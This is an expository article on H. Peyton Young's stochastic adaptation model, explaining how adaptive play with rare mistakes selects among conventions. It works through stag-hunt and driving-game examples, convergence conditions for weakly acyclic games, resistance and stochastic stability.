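# Young's stochastic adaptation model: how rare mistakes select among conventions

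## Why does game theory need an account of how conventions arise?

Young's stochastic adaptation model is a game-theoretic model of how a population settles on a convention and why it occasionally switches to another. The economist H. Peyton Young introduced it in the early 1990s. Members of a population repeatedly play the same game with changing partners. Each player looks at a small sample of other people's recent actions and picks the action that does best against it, but players occasionally make mistakes. Young (1993) proved in *The Evolution of Conventions* that when mistakes are very rare, the population will typically spend almost all of its time in one convention over the long run, and that this convention can be calculated.

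A convention here means a pattern of behaviour that people follow because they expect everyone else to follow it. Americans, for example, drive on the right and the British drive on the left. Neither side is better, but it matters a great deal that everyone picks the same one. Young (1996) points out in *The Economics of Convention* that without a convention, two drivers who met on a road would have to get out and negotiate who goes where. Railways had a similar problem in Australia, where New South Wales and Victoria had track of different widths until shortly before Young wrote, so every train between Sydney and Melbourne needed a mechanical switch on the way.

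Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose outcomes depend on several people. It is fairly easy to explain with game theory why a convention persists, but much harder to explain why a population has that convention rather than another.

### Best replies and equilibria

A game consists of players, the actions open to each of them, and a payoff for each player under every combination of actions. A payoff is a number that measures how much the player likes the outcome. For example, two drivers approaching each other on a narrow road can each keep left or right. Suppose each gets 1 if they pass safely and 0 if they do not. In each cell of the payoff table, the first number is driver A's payoff and the second is driver B's.

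| | B keeps left | B keeps right |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps left** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **A keeps right** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

A best reply is an action with the highest expected payoff, given what a player believes the others will do. The expected payoff is the average of the possible payoffs, each weighted by its probability. If driver A thinks B is more likely to keep right than left, A's best reply is to keep right. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of actions in which everyone's action is a best reply to everyone else's. It is strict if each player would do worse by changing alone.

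Both drivers keeping left is a strict equilibrium, and so is both keeping right. In a third equilibrium, each driver tosses a fair coin. This one is not strict, because both sides of the road are equally good against a coin-tosser, so a driver would lose nothing by deviating. Strictness matters for whether an equilibrium lasts. When players lose nothing by deviating, behaviour can drift away from the equilibrium, as a worked example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) demonstrates. A strict equilibrium can withstand some doubt, because a driver who is only fairly sure that others keep right will still keep right.

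### Why reasoning does not break the tie

Even if both drivers are perfectly rational, both know the payoffs, and each knows that the other knows them, they cannot work out which side to take by reasoning alone. The philosopher David Lewis built his theory of convention on problems of this kind in *Convention* (1969). Lewis imagines each player trying to work out the other's choice by replicating the other's reasoning. But the other player is doing the same, so each has to replicate the other's attempt to replicate their own reasoning, and so on. If a driver already has an expectation at some level, for instance that the other driver expects her to keep right, she can reason from it to a decision. The reasoning does not supply that first expectation, and in the driving game it could not, because any argument for keeping right becomes an equally good argument for keeping left when "right"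 and "left" are swapped.

Attempts to select an equilibrium by reasoning alone culminated in John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten's *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games* (1988). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007), their theory implies that two friends who want to meet, and who have two equally good restaurants to choose from, should randomise. They would then miss each other half the time, whereas in real life people do manage to meet.

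So something other than rationality must explain how players coordinate on an equilibrium. *Do People Play Nash Equilibrium?*, by the economist George Mailath (1998), reviews the usual candidates. Players could talk beforehand, but often they cannot, and when they disagree about which equilibrium is best, the talk becomes a bargaining game with several equilibria of its own. They might all know a theory that predicts one outcome, but such a theory is missing. Or one equilibrium might stand out, which Thomas Schelling called a focal point. When he asked people where and when they would try to meet a friend in New York, most chose noon at Grand Central Station. But which outcome stands out depends on the players' psychology and cannot be determined from the payoffs. Mailath thought the best available justification for equilibrium play was learning. People play similar games many times, see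 what others do, and adjust, so they can use past play to coordinate.

### The stag hunt

In the driving game the two conventions are equally good, so it matters little which one a country has. The choice does matter in a game based on a story from Jean-Jacques Rousseau. Two hunters can each go after a stag or a hare. They catch the stag only if both go after it. A hare is a poorer meal, but a hunter can catch one alone, and gets more if the other hunter isn't also chasing hares.

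| | Other hunts stag | Other hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Hunt stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Hunt hare** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

The game has two strict equilibria. If both hunters hunt stag, switching to hare lowers a hunter's payoff from 4 to 3, and if both hunt hare, switching to stag lowers it from 2 to 0.

How confident must a hunter be in the other before stag is worth the risk? Let p be the probability that the other hunts stag. Then

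- hunting stag has expected payoff 4p + 0(1 − p) = 4p;
- hunting hare has expected payoff 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p.

Hunting stag is a best reply only if 4p is at least 2 + p, which means p is at least 2/3. A hunter who thinks the other will probably hunt stag, say with probability 0.6, should still hunt hare.

The stag equilibrium is payoff dominant, which means it gives every player at least as much as any other equilibrium does. The hare equilibrium is risk dominant. In a game with two actions and two strict equilibria, the risk dominant equilibrium is the one with the larger product of the players' losses from deviating alone. Each hunter loses 1 by leaving the stag equilibrium and 2 by leaving the hare equilibrium, so the products are 1 × 1 = 1 for stag and 2 × 2 = 4 for hare. A simpler test works in symmetric games like this one: the risk dominant action is the one with the higher average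 payoff when the other player is equally likely to choose either action. Stag then yields 2 on average and hare yields 2.5.

Lewis measured how hard it is to coordinate on an equilibrium by how confident each person must be that the others will do their part. In his extreme example, a millionaire offers to divide a fortune among a thousand men if every one of them sends in ten dollars, but will keep whatever arrives if even one does not. Everyone paying is a very profitable equilibrium, but Lewis would keep his ten dollars. Mailath gives a milder example, in which high effort is worth 8 to a worker if the whole team works hard and nothing otherwise, while low effort is always worth 3. If each colleague works hard with probability one half, high effort is worth 4 on average in a team of two but only 2 in a team of three. The larger team is therefore more likely to settle for low effort, even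 though success is worth the same to each worker.

Sensible hunters will not necessarily agree on the stag. Harsanyi and Selten gave priority to payoff dominance, on the ground that players should have no trouble settling on an equilibrium they all prefer, but Harsanyi reversed the order in 1995. Mailath reports an observation by Robert Aumann that explains why even an agreement may not help. Under the payoffs above, a hare hunter gets 3 if the other hunts stag and only 2 if the other does not. Even a hunter who intends to hunt hares therefore has a reason to promise to hunt stag, so the other hunter learns nothing from the promise.

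### A process that keeps moving

Suppose a whole village plays the stag hunt in random pairs every year, and everyone chooses a best reply to what the village did the year before. If more than the threshold of two thirds hunted stag last year, everyone will hunt stag from now on, and if fewer did, everyone will hunt hare. The outcome therefore depends entirely on where the village starts. If we compare many villages with random starting points, the answer depends on how we draw those points.

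The situation changes if the village can occasionally leave a convention, for whatever reason. The mathematical tool for this is the Markov chain, which consists of a list of states and, for each state, the probabilities of being in each state one period later. These probabilities depend only on the present state.

Suppose a chain has only two states, in which a village hunts either stag or hare. A village hunting stag switches to hare by the next year with probability a = 0.10, and a village hunting hare switches to stag with probability b = 0.02. Two villages that start in different states then have the following probabilities of hunting stag in later years.

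| Years elapsed | Started with stag | Started with hare |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 0.40 | 0.12 |
| 20 | 0.23 | 0.15 |
| 50 | 0.17 | 0.17 |

After fifty years the starting point hardly matters. Both columns approach the chain's stationary distribution, which is the set of probabilities that another year leaves unchanged. To find it, call the stationary probability of stag q. For q to stay the same, the probability that flows out of stag each year must equal the probability that flows in, so q × a = (1 − q) × b, and therefore

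q = b / (a + b) = 0.02 / 0.12 = 1/6.

The stationary distribution also gives the share of time that a single village spends in each state over a very long period. A spell of stag hunting lasts ten years on average and a spell of hare hunting lasts fifty, so the village hunts stag for an average of ten years out of every sixty, which is again one sixth.

A chain has exactly one stationary distribution if it can get from every state to every other, directly or in several steps. With a = b = 0 the village stays wherever it starts, and every division of probability between the two states is stationary, so the calculation gives no prediction at all. (Convergence, as in the table, also requires that the chain not cycle. With a = b = 1 the village would alternate between stag and hare for ever, though it would still spend half its time on each.)

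The case that matters most is when both switches are very unlikely. Suppose it takes one mistake, with probability ε, to dislodge the stag convention, and two mistakes in the same year, with probability ε², to dislodge the hare convention. Then the share of time the village hunts stag is q = ε² / (ε + ε²) = ε / (1 + ε), which is about 9 per cent at ε = 0.1 and about 1 per cent at ε = 0.01. As ε shrinks further, both conventions last longer, but the share of stag goes to zero. If the probabilities were instead ε and 2ε, the share of stag would be two thirds however small ε became. So as mistakes become rarer, one convention takes over only if it takes more mistakes to dislodge than the other.

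### From Hume to the papers of 1990 and 1993

The idea that conventions grow out of repeated experience is much older than Young's model. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), David Hume described two men who row a boat in time with each other although they have exchanged no promises. He thought that property, language and money came about in the same way, and wrote that the rule about possessions "arises gradually, and acquires force by a slow progression". In *The Evolution of Social Norms*, Young (2015) takes Hume to mean in this passage that norms are equilibria of repeated games and that people arrive at them by learning.

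Lewis restated Hume's view using game theory, and *Convention for One Thought* (2026) describes his account as still arguably the received one in philosophy. Under his first, rough definition, a regularity of behaviour in a recurring situation is a convention if everyone conforms to it, everyone expects everyone else to, and everyone prefers to conform provided the others do. Lewis gives an example from Oberlin, Ohio, where the telephone exchange used to cut off local calls after three minutes. It soon became customary for the original caller to ring back while the other person waited. A rule that the person called should ring back would have worked almost as well. Precedent kept the actual rule going. People had seen it work, expected others to have seen the same, and so had reason to follow it again, which added another precedent.

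Lewis also required that nobody following a convention would gain if one other person behaved differently. The hare equilibrium in the table of payoffs fails this test, since each hare hunter would rather the other hunted the stag. Young defines a convention more broadly, as any equilibrium that everyone expects in an interaction that has more than one. By this definition, a village of hare hunters has a convention just as a village of stag hunters does.

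Lewis saw that precedent can be ambiguous. Suppose I rang you yesterday, the line went dead, and I rang back. If you ring me today and the line goes dead again, following precedent could mean that I ring back or that the caller does. The economist Robert Sugden has since made the same objection to learning models in general, which assume that players already agree on which features of the past to carry forward. The objection applies to Young's model too, because its players never disagree about what counts as the same game or the same action. Lewis said less about how the first precedents arise. Chance, agreement or a striking feature of one option could each produce one, but Lewis gave no way to tell which convention is more likely to result.

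The central notion of evolutionary game theory, which came out of biology, was a strategy that a small group of newcomers using another strategy cannot displace. Every strict equilibrium passes that test, so it cannot distinguish between left and right or stag and hare. The test also considers only a single disturbance, with no others after it. Dean Foster and Young argued in 1990 that the long run looks different when small shocks never stop. Two 1993 papers, one by Michihiro Kandori, Mailath and Rafael Rob and the other by Young, applied this idea to individuals who learn and make mistakes. In Young's model, players learn by sampling recent play, a process Young called adaptive play. Young later summed up the approach by describing conventions as many precedents that accumulate through a random process.

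In such a process, no convention is permanent. A village that hunts stag will eventually switch to hunting hare and later, perhaps much later, switch back. The question becomes which convention an observer would see most of the time and how the payoffs determine this, rather than which one rational players ought to choose.

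## How does adaptive play work, and when does it settle down?

In Young's adaptive play, new players are drawn at random from a large population each round, and they know only what they have heard about a few earlier rounds. Aurell and Karreskog (2020), in *Stochastic Stability of a Recency Weighted Sampling Dynamic*, give the example of buying a house. A bidder may never have bid for one before, but she knows how some recent sales went and expects her rivals to behave as bidders did in those sales.

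### One round of play

Without mistakes, each round of adaptive play has four steps.

1. Chance picks one player for each role in the game, for instance a buyer and a seller, from separate populations.
2. Each player draws a random sample of s rounds from the last m and sees what the other role did in them. The players draw independently, so they will often see different rounds.
3. Each player assumes that the sample is a fair guide to what the other will do, and chooses a best reply to it. A player with several equally good replies picks one of them at random.
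4. The new round enters the record and the oldest round drops out.

The number m is the memory and s is the sample size. The state of the process is the record of the last m rounds, which Newton (2008), in *Coalitional stochastic stability*, writes as

hₜ = (xₜ₋ₘ₊₁, …, xₜ),

where xₜ lists everyone's actions in round t. The probabilities for the next round depend only on this record, so the process is a Markov chain. Two players with two actions each can produce four different rounds, so a memory of four rounds already has 4⁴ = 256 possible states.

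Suppose a hunter from a hill village and a hunter from a valley village play the stag hunt each year, with m = 4 and s = 2. The last four rounds went like this.

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Hill hunter** | stag | stag | hare | hare |
| **Valley hunter** | stag | hare | stag | stag |

Because of the two-thirds threshold, a hunter who sees two rounds will hunt stag only if both show a stag. There are six ways to choose two rounds out of four. Three of the six pairs in the valley's record are all stag, so the next hill hunter hunts stag with probability 1/2. Only one of the six pairs in the hill's record is all stag, so the next valley hunter hunts stag with probability 1/6.

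Suppose the hill hunter goes for the stag in round 5 and the valley hunter for a hare, which has probability 1/2 × 5/6 = 5/12. Round 1 drops out, and each record now holds two stags and two hares. In round 6 each hunter chooses hare with probability 5/6, so both do with probability 25/36. If they do, the hill's record has only one stag left. In round 7 the valley hunter cannot draw two stags from that record and is certain to hunt hare, while the hill hunter does so with probability 5/6. If both hunt hare, each record then contains a single stag, no sample can contain two, and both villages hunt hares for good. Counting from the end of round 5, the chance of this happening by round 7 is 25/36 × 5/6, or about 58 per cent.

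The same record can also lead to the stag. If both hunters draw only stags in rounds 6 to 9, the whole memory fills with stag hunting. This has a probability of 1/36 × 1/12 × 1/4 × 1/2 = 1/3456, but there are also slower routes. So the outcome now depends on chance as well as the starting point.

### Why a convention holds

Once all m rounds in the record show both villages hunting hare, every possible sample is the same. A hunter who sees only hares has one best reply, hunting hare, so the next round adds an identical entry to the record. A convention in Young's model is therefore an absorbing state, meaning a state that the Markov chain never leaves.

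Bokrantz (2010) notes in *Nash equilibrium selection by convention* that every absorbing state is also a convention. The record shifts by one place each round, so it can stay the same only if all m rounds are alike. If the players are certain to repeat those actions, each action must be the only best reply to the others, so the actions form a strict equilibrium.

### Why players should not see everything

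Players who see the entire record may never coordinate. Take the driving game with m = s = 1, and suppose that driver A kept left and driver B kept right in the last round. The next driver in A's role sees that B's side kept right, and so keeps right. The next driver in B's role sees that A's side kept left, and so keeps left. They have swapped sides and still collide. In the round after that, the drivers swap back, and the cycle repeats forever.

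Now let the memory be two rounds while each driver still sees only one of them. After two rounds of swapping, both records contain one left and one right, so each driver keeps left or right with equal probability. Half the time they end up on the same side. Suppose both kept right. A's role now has a record of two rights, so the next B is certain to keep right. B's role has a record of one left and one right, so the next A keeps right with probability 1/2. The calculation for left is the same. The drivers have a one in four chance of reaching a convention within the next two rounds, and they get further chances if they miss it.

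A longer memory does not help play settle down if everyone sees all of it. Wicks and Greenwald (2012), in *An Algorithm for Computing Stochastically Stable Distributions*, computed what happens in the battle of the sexes when both players see all of the last two rounds (m = s = 2). In this game, a woman prefers the ballet and a man prefers football, but both would rather be together than apart. They found a cycle in which the two never meet. Each goes to his or her own favourite twice. Having seen the other do this, both switch and miss each other again. Each has now seen the other insist once and give way once, so both go back to their own favourites.

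Bokrantz recounts Young's version of this problem, which works for any m. Two people meet at a door, and each can yield or go ahead. If exactly one yields, that person gets 1 and the other gets √2. Otherwise both get nothing. Against someone who yields a fraction f of the time, going ahead is worth √2 × f and yielding is worth 1 − f, so going ahead is better when f is above 1/(1 + √2), or about 0.414. This threshold is irrational and f is a ratio of whole numbers, so there is never a tie. If the two roles have done the same thing as each other in each of the last m rounds, and both players see all m, they reason from identical evidence and match again, so they block each other or wait for each other for ever.

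Fictitious play, an older theory that George Brown proposed in 1951, has the same weakness. Each player counts every round since the beginning and chooses a best reply to the overall frequencies. If both people at the door yield in round 1, they then both go ahead twice, yield, go ahead, yield, go ahead twice and yield again. In the long run each yields about 41 per cent of the time, which matches the equilibrium in which both players randomise. If they randomised independently at that rate, they would get through the door nearly half the time, but here they never do. Young gave a similar example, and *From Weak Learning to Strong Learning in Fictitious Play Type Algorithms* (2015) explains that the average of past play can approach an equilibrium while actual play never comes near one.

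The averages do approach equilibrium in some important classes of game, including two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss. But Lloyd Shapley showed in 1964 that in other games even the averages can cycle. Aurell and Karreskog point out another drawback. Each new round counts for less than the one before, so after a thousand rounds, another one moves the average by only about a thousandth. The first few rounds therefore have a large effect on the outcome, and any cycle takes longer and longer to complete. In adaptive play, a new round always makes up 1/m of the record. The players also draw different samples, so the two people at the door do not stay synchronized.

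### Weakly acyclic games

Random sampling can break some cycles but not others, depending on the game's best replies. Melo and Lopes (2007), in *Convergence of independent adaptive learners*, draw these replies as a graph with a point for every combination of actions and an arrow for every switch by a single player to a best reply. A strict equilibrium is a point with no arrow leading out of it. The game is weakly acyclic if every point has a path of arrows leading to a strict equilibrium.

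In the stag hunt, if one hunter goes for the stag and the other for a hare, either can switch and produce an equilibrium, so one step is enough. In the prisoner's dilemma, two prisoners can each stay silent or confess, and whatever the other does, each does better by confessing. Reaching equilibrium takes up to two steps, because if both start silent, one confesses and then the other does.

These games are called "weakly" acyclic because only some of the paths have to reach an equilibrium, while others may cycle. Milchtaich's *Potentials and Weak Potentials in Acyclic and Weakly Acyclic Games* gives the example of games like chess, in which players move in turn and see every earlier move. These always have a path to an equilibrium, though not necessarily a strict one, and generally also have paths that cycle. Many games are weakly acyclic. Khan (2018), in *Games Between Responsive Behavioural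 Rules*, includes coordination games, the standard bargaining game and team effort games. Arieli and Young (2016), in *Stochastic learning dynamics and speed of convergence in population games*, add games that players can solve by repeatedly ruling out bad actions, and games in which one player doing more of something makes it more worthwhile for others to do more of it.

### The convergence theorem

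For each combination of actions, count the steps in the shortest path of best replies to a strict equilibrium. Let L be the largest of these counts. Young's theorem, as Melo and Lopes restate it, is that if a game is weakly acyclic and

s ≤ m / (L + 2),

then adaptive play reaches a convention with probability one from any starting point. In the stag hunt L is 1, so it is enough that players sample no more than a third of the rounds in memory. In the prisoner's dilemma L is 2, and a quarter is enough.

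The proof, which Khan sets out for two players, relies on a lucky series of samples that would lead to a convention. Suppose that for s rounds in a row, every hill hunter and every valley hunter draws the same s rounds, those just before the series began. The hill hunters then all have the same evidence, so they can all choose the same action, and the same is true of the valley hunters. The record now ends in a run of s identical rounds. If these rounds show a strict equilibrium, later players may draw all their samples from the run and extend it until it fills the memory.

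If the run does not show an equilibrium, a path of best replies leads to one. Say the path begins with a switch by the hill hunters. For the next s rounds, the hill hunters happen to sample the recent run, so they switch to the best reply. The valley hunters happen to sample the older rounds that led them to their present action, so they repeat it. This produces a new run of s identical rounds, one step further along the path. After at most L such steps, the run shows a strict equilibrium.

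This also explains the L + 2. If a role switches late, its original sample must stay in memory the whole time. That sample takes up s rounds, the first run another s, and the steps along the path up to L × s more, for a total of up to (L + 2)s.

The lucky series may be very improbable, but its probability is not zero. Because there are finitely many states, there is a number of rounds M and a positive probability p such that, from any state, the process reaches a convention within M rounds with probability at least p. The probability that it has not reached one after r blocks of M rounds is at most (1 − p)ʳ. If p were one in a hundred, this bound would be below 1 per cent after 500 blocks. The argument proves that play settles down eventually, but it gives no useful estimate of how soon.

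The condition on s is sufficient but often not necessary. In the hunting example above, players sampled half of the memory, more than the third that the theorem allows, and the villages could still settle. Holdahl and van den Nouweland (2024), in *Minimally incomplete sampling and convergence of adaptive play in 2×2 games*, proved that in coordination games with two players and two actions, any s smaller than m is enough for play to settle. Much of the literature assumes that players sample at most half of the memory, which is stricter than necessary for these games.

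A more serious limit is that the proof relies on luck, which matters less when many people act at once. *Sampling dynamics and stable mixing in hawk-dove games* (2021) studies a relative of the doorway game played between two populations, in which people revise their actions after sampling the other population's actions. In each of the game's two strict equilibria, one side is aggressive and the other gives way. Yet under certain conditions, and if some people take small samples, both populations settle into a lasting mix of the two actions, provided both actions were in use on both sides at the start. In a very large population, lucky and unlucky samples cancel out, so the long run of identical samples in Young's proof has practically no chance of occurring.

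### Games in which play never settles

A game can have a strict equilibrium and still not be weakly acyclic. In the following game, each player can call heads, call tails or stay at home. If both make a call, the row player wins when the calls match and the column player wins when they differ.

| | heads | tails | home |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Heads** | 3, 0 | 0, 3 | 0, 0 |
| **Tails** | 0, 3 | 3, 0 | 0, 0 |
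| **Home** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Both staying at home is a strict equilibrium. But suppose both players call heads. The column player's best reply is to switch to tails. The row player then switches to tails, the column player to heads, and the row player to heads, which returns them to the start. No best reply leads out of this cycle. Sampling cannot break it either, because against any mixture of heads and tails the better call is worth at least 1.5 on average, while staying at home is worth nothing. So if neither player has stayed at home in the last m rounds, neither ever will. According to Bokrantz, Young's own example has a best-reply cycle of twelve steps.

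*Game Connectivity and Adaptive Dynamics* (2023) shows that when there are many players and no player is ever indifferent between two actions, all but a small fraction of games that have an equilibrium without randomising are weakly acyclic. Young's theorem therefore covers nearly all of them. However, this result is about games whose payoffs are drawn at random, and the payoffs in games that people actually face are not. Other simple adaptive rules also fail in some games. Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell proved that no such rule can find an equilibrium without randomising in every game that has one. *Game connectivity and adaptive dynamics in many-action games* (2026) shows that a very simple rule, in which players choose best replies but sometimes repeat their last action, finds one in all but a vanishingly small fraction of these games.

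Even when play never settles, it can stay within part of the game. Sjaak Hurkens proved that play always ends up in a minimal curb set in a version of the model where a player can draw the same past round more than once. A curb set, short for "closed under rational behaviour", is a collection of actions that contains every best reply to any belief that the other players will choose from that collection. It is minimal if it contains no smaller curb set. A strict equilibrium is a minimal curb set with one action per player. In the game above, heads and tails form another minimal curb set.

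Aurell and Karreskog think Young's model poorly describes behaviour inside a set like heads and tails. Its memory ends abruptly after m rounds, so what happens next depends heavily on whether the round about to drop out is a head or a tail. They regard the resulting patterns as a by-product of the model. In their version, the memory fades gradually. The chance of sampling the round τ places back is (1 − β)β^(τ−1), with β between 0 and 1, so at β = 0.9 the latest round has a 10 per cent chance and the tenth latest about 4 per cent. They show that if mistakes are rare and the set has no more than two actions per player, play generally gathers around the equilibrium in which players randomise, or near it when samples are small. In the game above, that would mean calling heads about half the time.

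### Are the players too simple?

Players in this model are myopic. They choose the best action for the current round, treat the recent past as a guide to the present, and never try to influence what others will do later. In a later survey, Young places the model in the middle of the range of rationality, with people who have purposes and adapt to what they expect of others but do not understand the whole process they are part of. He defends this by arguing that in a large population where people meet at random, one person could rarely change the course of events within a reasonable time.

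Young makes an exception for small, close-knit groups such as villages and religious communities, where a respected leader who sets a public example might move everyone to a new norm. But these leaders also have the most to lose if the attempt fails, so he suggests they may be among the least willing to try. He notes that duelling lasted as long as it did partly because it was entrenched among the upper classes.

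The model also needs players to be anonymous. A player learns from a sample how people in a role behave, but nothing about the particular person they are about to meet. A hill hunter who knew that today's partner always hunted stag would not need the record. If the same two hunters met every year, they could also reward or punish each other.

Young's defence explains why people do not try to steer the process, but not why they fail to predict it. The two drivers who swap sides for ever cannot change what the rest of the population does, but they could surely notice the pattern. Sáez-Martí and Weibull (1999), in *Clever Agents in Young's Evolutionary Bargaining Model*, therefore let some players predict an ordinary opponent's best reply and choose a best reply to that.

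In the driving game with m = s = 1, one clever driver is enough to end the swapping. If A kept left last time, a clever A foresees that B will now keep left, so A keeps left again and they pass safely. But two clever drivers are no better off than two ordinary ones, because each expects the other to switch sides and so doesn't switch, and they collide every time.

Sáez-Martí and Weibull found that clever players have an advantage in bargaining in some cases. But if everyone is equally well informed about the past, the long-run division as mistakes become rare is the same as without clever players. *Clever agents in adaptive learning* (Matros, 2000) extended the analysis to all two-player games with finitely many actions. As long as some players are not clever, the process selects the same minimal curb set as it would without clever players, although how often players use each action within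 that set may change.

Players can also be less sophisticated than Young assumed. Khan shows that in two-player weakly acyclic games without ties, again if samples are small enough relative to memory, play reaches a convention as long as players have some chance of choosing the best reply when their sample shows the other side always doing the same thing. When the sample is mixed, they can follow any rule. To stay in the convention, players must be certain to choose the best reply to a unanimous sample. An extreme optimist, who sees one stag among ten hares and goes after the stag, meets both conditions. A population of such optimists would settle on a convention as surely as Young's players do, but not necessarily on the same one.

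## What changes when players sometimes make mistakes?

Without mistakes, villages that have settled on hares never go back to the stag. Young therefore gives each player a small probability ε, the mistake rate, of not choosing a best reply in each round. This probability doesn't depend on the current state or on how much the mistake lowers the player's payoff. "Mistake" is a broad term here. Young (1996), in *Social Coordination and Social Change*, mentions preachers and radicals who argue that people should live differently, but thinks ordinary variation between individuals is probably a more important source of change. Blume (1995), in *Population Games*, lists experiments, random preferences and limits to people's rationality that the model leaves out.

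### Why the starting point stops mattering

In the hill and valley villages, again with m = 4 and s = 2, a hunter goes for the stag only after seeing two stags. Over four rounds the hunters make eight choices, which replace the whole record. If ε is no more than one half, a hunter takes any given action with a probability of at least ε, because even the wrong action can happen by mistake. So the villages can get from any of the 256 states to any other in four rounds, with a probability of at least ε⁸. At ε = 0.1 that minimum is one in a hundred million.

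Suppose one pair of villages starts with all stags and another starts with all hares. In every four rounds, each pair has a chance of at least ε⁸ of ending with a record of only hares, so the chance that both do is at least ε¹⁶. This will eventually happen. From then on, both pairs have the same probabilities, so their later play doesn't depend on where they began. The process therefore has a single stationary distribution, and every starting point leads to it.

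In the driving game with m = s = 1 and no mistakes, the drivers either keep left forever, keep right forever, or keep swapping sides and colliding. Each of these is a recurrent class, a set of states that the mistake-free process never leaves and within which it can get from any state to any other. A convention is a recurrent class with only one state. Which class the drivers end up in depends on where they start.

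With mistakes, the drivers move among keeping left, keeping right and colliding. If both kept left last time, driver B alone errs with probability ε(1 − ε), causing a collision. From that collision, driver A alone errs with the same probability, which puts both back on the left. Every other move in this game is also as likely as its reverse, so the stationary distribution gives each of the four states a probability of 1/4. The long-run prediction is now unique and does not depend on the starting point, but it is not a convention, because the drivers collide half the time however rare mistakes are.

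### Resistance

As ε shrinks, some transitions become unlikely much faster than others. The resistance of a transition is the power of ε to which its probability is roughly proportional when ε is small. If both villages have hunted only hares for four rounds, the possibilities for the next round are as follows.

| Next round | Probability | Resistance |
|---|---|---|
| Both hunt hare | (1 − ε)² | 0 |
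| Only the hill hunter hunts stag | ε(1 − ε) | 1 |
| Only the valley hunter hunts stag | ε(1 − ε) | 1 |
| Both hunt stag | ε² | 2 |

Under uniform mistakes, the resistance of a transition is the smallest number of mistakes needed to make it. Transitions that are impossible even with mistakes, such as one that changes what happened two rounds ago, have infinite resistance.

The villages usually pass through several states on the way from one convention to another. The resistance of a path is the sum of the resistances of its steps, and the resistance from one convention to another is the lowest resistance of any path from the first to the second.

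In the hare convention, one mistaken stag doesn't change anyone's best reply, because no sample can then contain two. If two hill hunters in a row hunt stag by mistake, the next valley hunter sees both with probability 1/6, and then hunting stag is the best reply. If the valley hunter after that draws the same two rounds, the valley's record also has two stags, and with lucky samples both villages can reach the stag convention without another mistake. The resistance from hare to stag is therefore 2.

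In the other direction, from stag to hare, a single mistake is enough, so the resistance is 1. If a hill hunter hunts hare by mistake, half of the possible samples contain that choice, so the next valley hunter also hunts hare with probability 1/2. Hare hunting can then spread through both records.

The sampling probabilities of 1/6 and 1/2 do not affect the resistance, because they stay the same as ε shrinks. Counting mistakes this way assumes that players make them independently. If a rumour misled both hunters at once, a double mistake might have a probability of order ε rather than ε².

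Resistance need not be a whole number. In *Evolving Rules* (2025), firms sometimes choose the wrong output and, less often, adopt a different rule for choosing it. If the first mistake has probability ε and the second ε^1.5, a transition that needs one of each has a resistance of 2.5.

### The three conditions

Young's results hold for any process that satisfies three conditions, not just for adaptive play. A family of Markov chains, one for each small positive ε, is a regular perturbation of the mistake-free chain if:

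1. for every positive ε, the chain is irreducible, meaning that it can get from every state to every other, and aperiodic, meaning that its returns to a state are not restricted to multiples of some number of rounds greater than one;
2. as ε goes to zero, every transition probability approaches its value in the mistake-free chain;
3. every transition that is possible with mistakes has a probability that behaves like c × ε^r for small ε, where c is a positive constant and r, the resistance, is zero or more.

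Newton notes that adaptive play meets the first condition as long as every combination of actions has some chance of occurring by mistake. The process can then reach every state from any other, and it is aperiodic because a village in a convention can stay there for another round. The second condition holds because players follow the mistake-free rule with probability approaching one as ε approaches zero. The third holds because the probability of a round is a sum of terms, each with some number of factors of ε and 1 − ε, and the terms with the fewest factors of ε dominate when ε is small.

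Without the third condition, there may be no long-run prediction. Betz and Le Roux (2015), in *Stable states of perturbed Markov chains*, give an example with two states, x and y. The process leaves x with probability ε² and leaves y with probability ε^(2 + cos(1/ε)). As ε shrinks, the second exponent keeps swinging between 1 and 3. When ε is about 0.0159, the exponent is 3 and the process spends 98 per cent of its time in y. When ε is about 0.0152, the exponent is 1 and the process spends 1.5 per cent of its time there. These swings continue as ε goes to zero, so neither state's share of the time stays above a positive minimum.

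Betz and Le Roux show that a weaker condition is enough: for any two transition probabilities, or products of them, one stays at most a constant multiple of the other as ε goes to zero. Mistakes in a real population are unlikely to behave like those in the example, and uniform mistakes never do.

### Stochastic stability

Write μ^ε(x) for the long-run probability of state x when the mistake rate is ε. The state x is stochastically stable if

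lim μ^ε(x) > 0 as ε → 0.

A state is stochastically stable if the share of time the process spends in it does not vanish as mistakes become rarer. Young also puts this in terms of all the stochastically stable states together. The process spends at least 99 per cent of its time in them whenever the mistake rate is small enough, and the same holds for any other share below 100 per cent.

Suppose there are two conventions, A and B. Leaving A takes three mistakes and has probability ε³, and leaving B takes two and has probability ε². As before, the flows in the two directions must balance, so

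μ(A) × ε³ = μ(B) × ε², and therefore μ(A) / μ(B) = 1/ε.

| ε | Chance of leaving A | Chance of leaving B | Odds of A against B | Share of time in A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 10 to 1 | 90.9% |
| 0.01 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 10,000 | 100 to 1 | 99.0% |
| 0.001 | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 1 million | 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% |

Only A is stochastically stable. B also becomes harder and harder to leave, but A does so faster.

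Adaptive play has many more than two states, but the same comparison works. Blume shows that the ratio of two states' long-run probabilities depends only on the chance of getting from the first to the second before returning to the first, and the chance of the reverse. For the hill and valley villages, the chance of getting from all hares to all stags before returning to all hares is of order ε², and the chance of the reverse is of order ε. The odds of all hares against all stags therefore grow like 1/ε as ε shrinks, so hunting hare is the stochastically stable convention.

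Constant factors don't affect which convention is selected in the limit, but they can matter a great deal at a realistic mistake rate. Suppose that leaving A has probability 50ε³ instead of ε³, perhaps because the three mistakes can happen in many ways. The odds of A against B are then 1/(50ε). At ε = 0.1, B is five times as likely as A. At ε = 0.01, A is twice as likely as B, and at ε = 0.001 it is twenty times as likely. A is still the only stochastically stable convention, but a population with a mistake rate of 10 per cent would follow B most of the time.

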